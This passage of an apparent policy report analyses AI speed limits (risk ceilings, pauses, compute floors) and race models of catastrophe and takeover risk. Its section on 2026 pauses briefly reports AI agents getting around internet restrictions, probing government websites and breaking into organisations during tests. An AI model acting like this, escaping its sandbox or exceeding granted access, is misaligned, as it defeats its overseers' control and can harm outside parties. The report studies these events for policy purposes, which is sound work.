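However, the transition would take 18 months without a ceiling, and a ceiling could lengthen it. If it took 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.57 percent a month to keep the total risk at 40 percent. If three companies each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 59 percent. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, because slower progress means more months of permitted risk.

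The project itself calls its ceiling of one percent a month "enormously high". It notes that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The ceiling allows about 14,000 times that chance per hour, for a far worse event.

### When a risk ceiling and a deadline conflict

A government that slows AI down may want to promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will be too short for a rival to catch up. Gan shows that it may be unable to keep both promises, because nobody knows how productive safety research is.

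His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's 18 months and allows 12 months of delay, so companies have 30 months. The ceiling is a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety research, merely having the final model in use would carry a hazard 57 times the combined ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard 5.8 times.

In Gan's main case, each halving takes 2.9 months if companies put all their computing power into safety. If safety research is actually *a* times as productive as he assumes, meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2/*a* months.

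| Productivity *a* | Shortest possible time | Possible within 30 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | Yes |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Yes |
| 0.57 | 30 months | Only just |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.25 | 69 months | No |

If productivity may be below 0.57, the government can't guarantee both promises under any rule. The 30-month test is also too generous, because companies that put everything into safety research would never develop the final model.

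Gan then looks for a plan that works. For the first 12 months, companies stop capability research and spend all their computing power on safety, while their stock of chips quadruples. They can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and put the other seven eighths into safety research. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69.

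When *a* is exactly 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75 percent chance at full speed, but that figure assumes an *a* of 1. Full speed would be even more dangerous if safety research were less productive. When *a* is 1 in both cases, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent under the plan and 75 percent at full speed.

Customers get no AI services for 30 months, so they lose everything they would have had in the first two years. Yet over five years they lose only 13 percent of the total value, because most of that value comes after the plan ends. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months and that better models make each unit of it more valuable. At full speed, five years of services are therefore worth almost 14 times as much as two years.

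Companies probably could not carry out this plan, because without customers they would have no revenue from AI for two and a half years while buying the chips that the plan depends on. Gan assumes that the growth in chips would be the same under any rule.

Better evidence about safety research would reduce the services that customers lose under the promises. If the government knew that *a* was at least 1, companies could work only on safety for 7.5 months and then divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five years' services instead of 13 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

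Every input to these results is a judgement or an assumption, as Gan says. Others see much less danger than 75 percent. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. The figures of 8 and 13 percent are therefore not forecasts. The conflict between the promises doesn't depend on those figures, because any strict ceiling requires a minimum of safety knowledge, which takes time to produce.

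Gan also tested several kinds of limit under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. He set each limit to cause a year of delay.

| Limit | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Risk ceiling | From 74 points lower to 24 points higher |
| Lag on research models | From 36 points lower to 12 points higher |

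A risk ceiling can increase the danger because it slows companies late, when their models are already dangerous. The AI Futures Project prefers late delay because stronger models can help with safety research. The best timing depends on whether safety lessons from weaker models still work on stronger ones. If they all do, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half of what researchers learn stops working as models get stronger, and stronger models make their research three times as productive, the best pause starts in month 9. But that pause still leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 30 percent after an immediate pause. On these numbers, compute floors are safer than a risk ceiling for a government that doesn't know which assumptions are right.

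### What made companies pause in 2026

Companies paused some of their own work between July and September 2026. After OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

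A model's level of capability prompted another pause. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026).

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

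In late September, OpenAI announced its widest pause, which covered training, testing and any tool use by its most capable models, apart from work it exempted. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

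None of these companies said it was responding to a measured rate of progress. Incidents came before most of the pauses, and a capability level prompted the one in early August. That is understandable, since a company can find an attack in its records within days but needs months of results to recognise an acceleration. The short pauses did little to slow AI down. If the time horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks leaves the horizon only about 8 percent shorter than it would have been. The pauses gave the companies useful time for repairs, but a speed limit would have to last much longer.

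### If rivals keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone much safer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that money makes stopping harder, and cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between three companies. Each bears only part of the danger it creates, and arriving earlier improves its chance of becoming the market leader. A company acting alone therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083. If all three acted together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

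| Arrangement | Share of computing power for research | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One nearly stops, two respond | 35% at the other two | | 57% |
| Common limit with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves about a quarter as much as the common limit without a deadline. That supports Amodei's view that companies need to coordinate. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for audits and internal controls at companies but doesn't limit their speed, so in this model it wouldn't slow the race.

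Gan chose how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning so that the companies in his model would put half their computing power into research. We therefore can't use the model to learn how strongly competition drives real companies. The common limit also removes less risk if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the limit removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

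Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers more hope for voluntary restraint. Its two companies can watch each other and change speed at any time, whereas each company in Gan's model chooses its research share once. The danger depends on how far AI is ahead of safety, which improves at a fixed speed. If a disaster is unlikely even when AI is ahead, the companies always race. If it is moderately likely, they may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is very likely, racing forever is not in their interest, because a disaster would end their profits too.

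This gives profit-seeking companies a reason to hold back, but only if they can see what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models until release, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would help, even if they had no power to stop anyone.

Rivalry between countries is harder to manage because no single government can impose a limit on all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems unacceptable. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has some time to spare. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies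 stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. American companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft.

Gan (2026) works through this case in *Agreements Have a Clock*. At full speed in both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause cuts it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses, and to 27 percent if both do. The leader can't safely pause alone for longer than that, because the follower would overtake it, but a joint pause could last 24 months and cut the chance to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes developing its AI. If the other country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, the chance is still 79 percent with a joint 24-month pause.

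Agreements also weaken with time. Chips accumulate during a pause, so a country that breaks the agreement can catch up faster with a leader that is still paused. In Gan's example, catching up would take 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. As this time shrinks, each side needs more monitoring, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to 31.8 months. Gan made up the values that the two countries put on winning and surviving, so these dates only illustrate the mechanism. A five-year pause, like the one in the AI Futures Project's international plan, would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the chips themselves.

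The best limit also depends on what the rival does. If the rival keeps racing, a risk ceiling or a lag on research models makes the leader's AI safer but raises the danger worldwide. Both slow the leader late, so the rival can catch up when the models are most dangerous. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly, which avoids this problem.

### Subjective estimates, lost benefits and concentrated power

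A risk ceiling depends on assessors' opinions. If one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.2 percent and another at 5 percent, the average is 2.6 percent, and the company fails a 1 percent test because of one estimate. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and notes that existing outside reviews, such as METR's, don't give numerical risk estimates. It answers that we can't wait for a record of failures when a catastrophe would be irreversible. It would average several assessors' estimates and give each assessor the same weight for every company.

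That makes the estimates more consistent, but not more accurate. Until assessors have shown that they can judge such risks, it would be better to define the legal limit by computing power and use their estimates to decide when to change it.

How much benefit we lose depends on what the rule restricts. Gan assumes companies normally use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers. The 70 percent floor would at first give customers over 50 percent more computing power, so existing AI could become cheaper or more widely available. Customers would still wait longer for better models, and for any cures that need them. A pause that moves chips to safety research instead gives today's customers no extra computing power, and Gan's plan for keeping both promises leaves them with none for 30 months.

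Limits can also concentrate power. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established companies. Officials could also misuse a risk ceiling by having assessors treat companies they dislike more harshly than others. The AI Futures Project considers compute floors safer in this respect. The floors apply equally to every frontier company, and an official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch, because the chips either served customers or didn't. If companies set the limits together, competition authorities would have to make sure the agreement covered only research and safety, not prices.

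In Gan's model of the race, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, because each additional rival makes the others hurry. The model includes only the danger of losing control of AI, not what two very powerful companies might do with it, so it doesn't settle whether AI companies should merge. A common limit could slow the race without reducing the number of companies. In the model, if every company puts the same share of its computing power into research, the danger is the same however many companies there are, though Gan built that in as an assumption.
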